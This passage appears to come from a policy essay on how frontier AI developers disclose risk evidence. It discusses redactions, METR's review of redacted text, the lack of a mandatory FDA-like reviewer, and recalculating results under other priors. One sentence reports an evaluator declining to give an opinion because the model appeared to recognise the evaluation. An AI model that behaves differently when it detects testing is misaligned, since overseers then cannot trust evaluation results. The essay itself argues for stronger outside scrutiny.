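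Some of the evidence is confidential. Anthropic explains in its risk report on Mythos Preview that it redacts text that could increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information without enough public benefit to justify it. These are fair reasons to withhold a transcript of a cyberattack, but they seldom apply to the weight of a prior or the number of tests. When text is withheld for these reasons, a trusted outsider can still read the full version. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* describes such an arrangement, in which METR saw all the redacted text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate.

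The hardest objection to answer is that AI has no reviewer like FDA. FDA itself checks the calculations in a Bayesian device trial, and the company cannot sell the device until FDA is satisfied. Neither the United States nor the EU requires a frontier model to pass such a review before release. An outside evaluator can decline to give an opinion, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one did so because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. But a private evaluator has no legal power to delay a release for that reason.

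Disclosure partly makes up for this, because anyone with a spreadsheet can use the counts in the table to recalculate the result under another prior. But an outsider cannot confirm from the table that the developer ran 3,000 different tasks, or that none ended in serious harm. To make that possible, the developer would have to give an evaluator the task logs and the right to publish a different figure.
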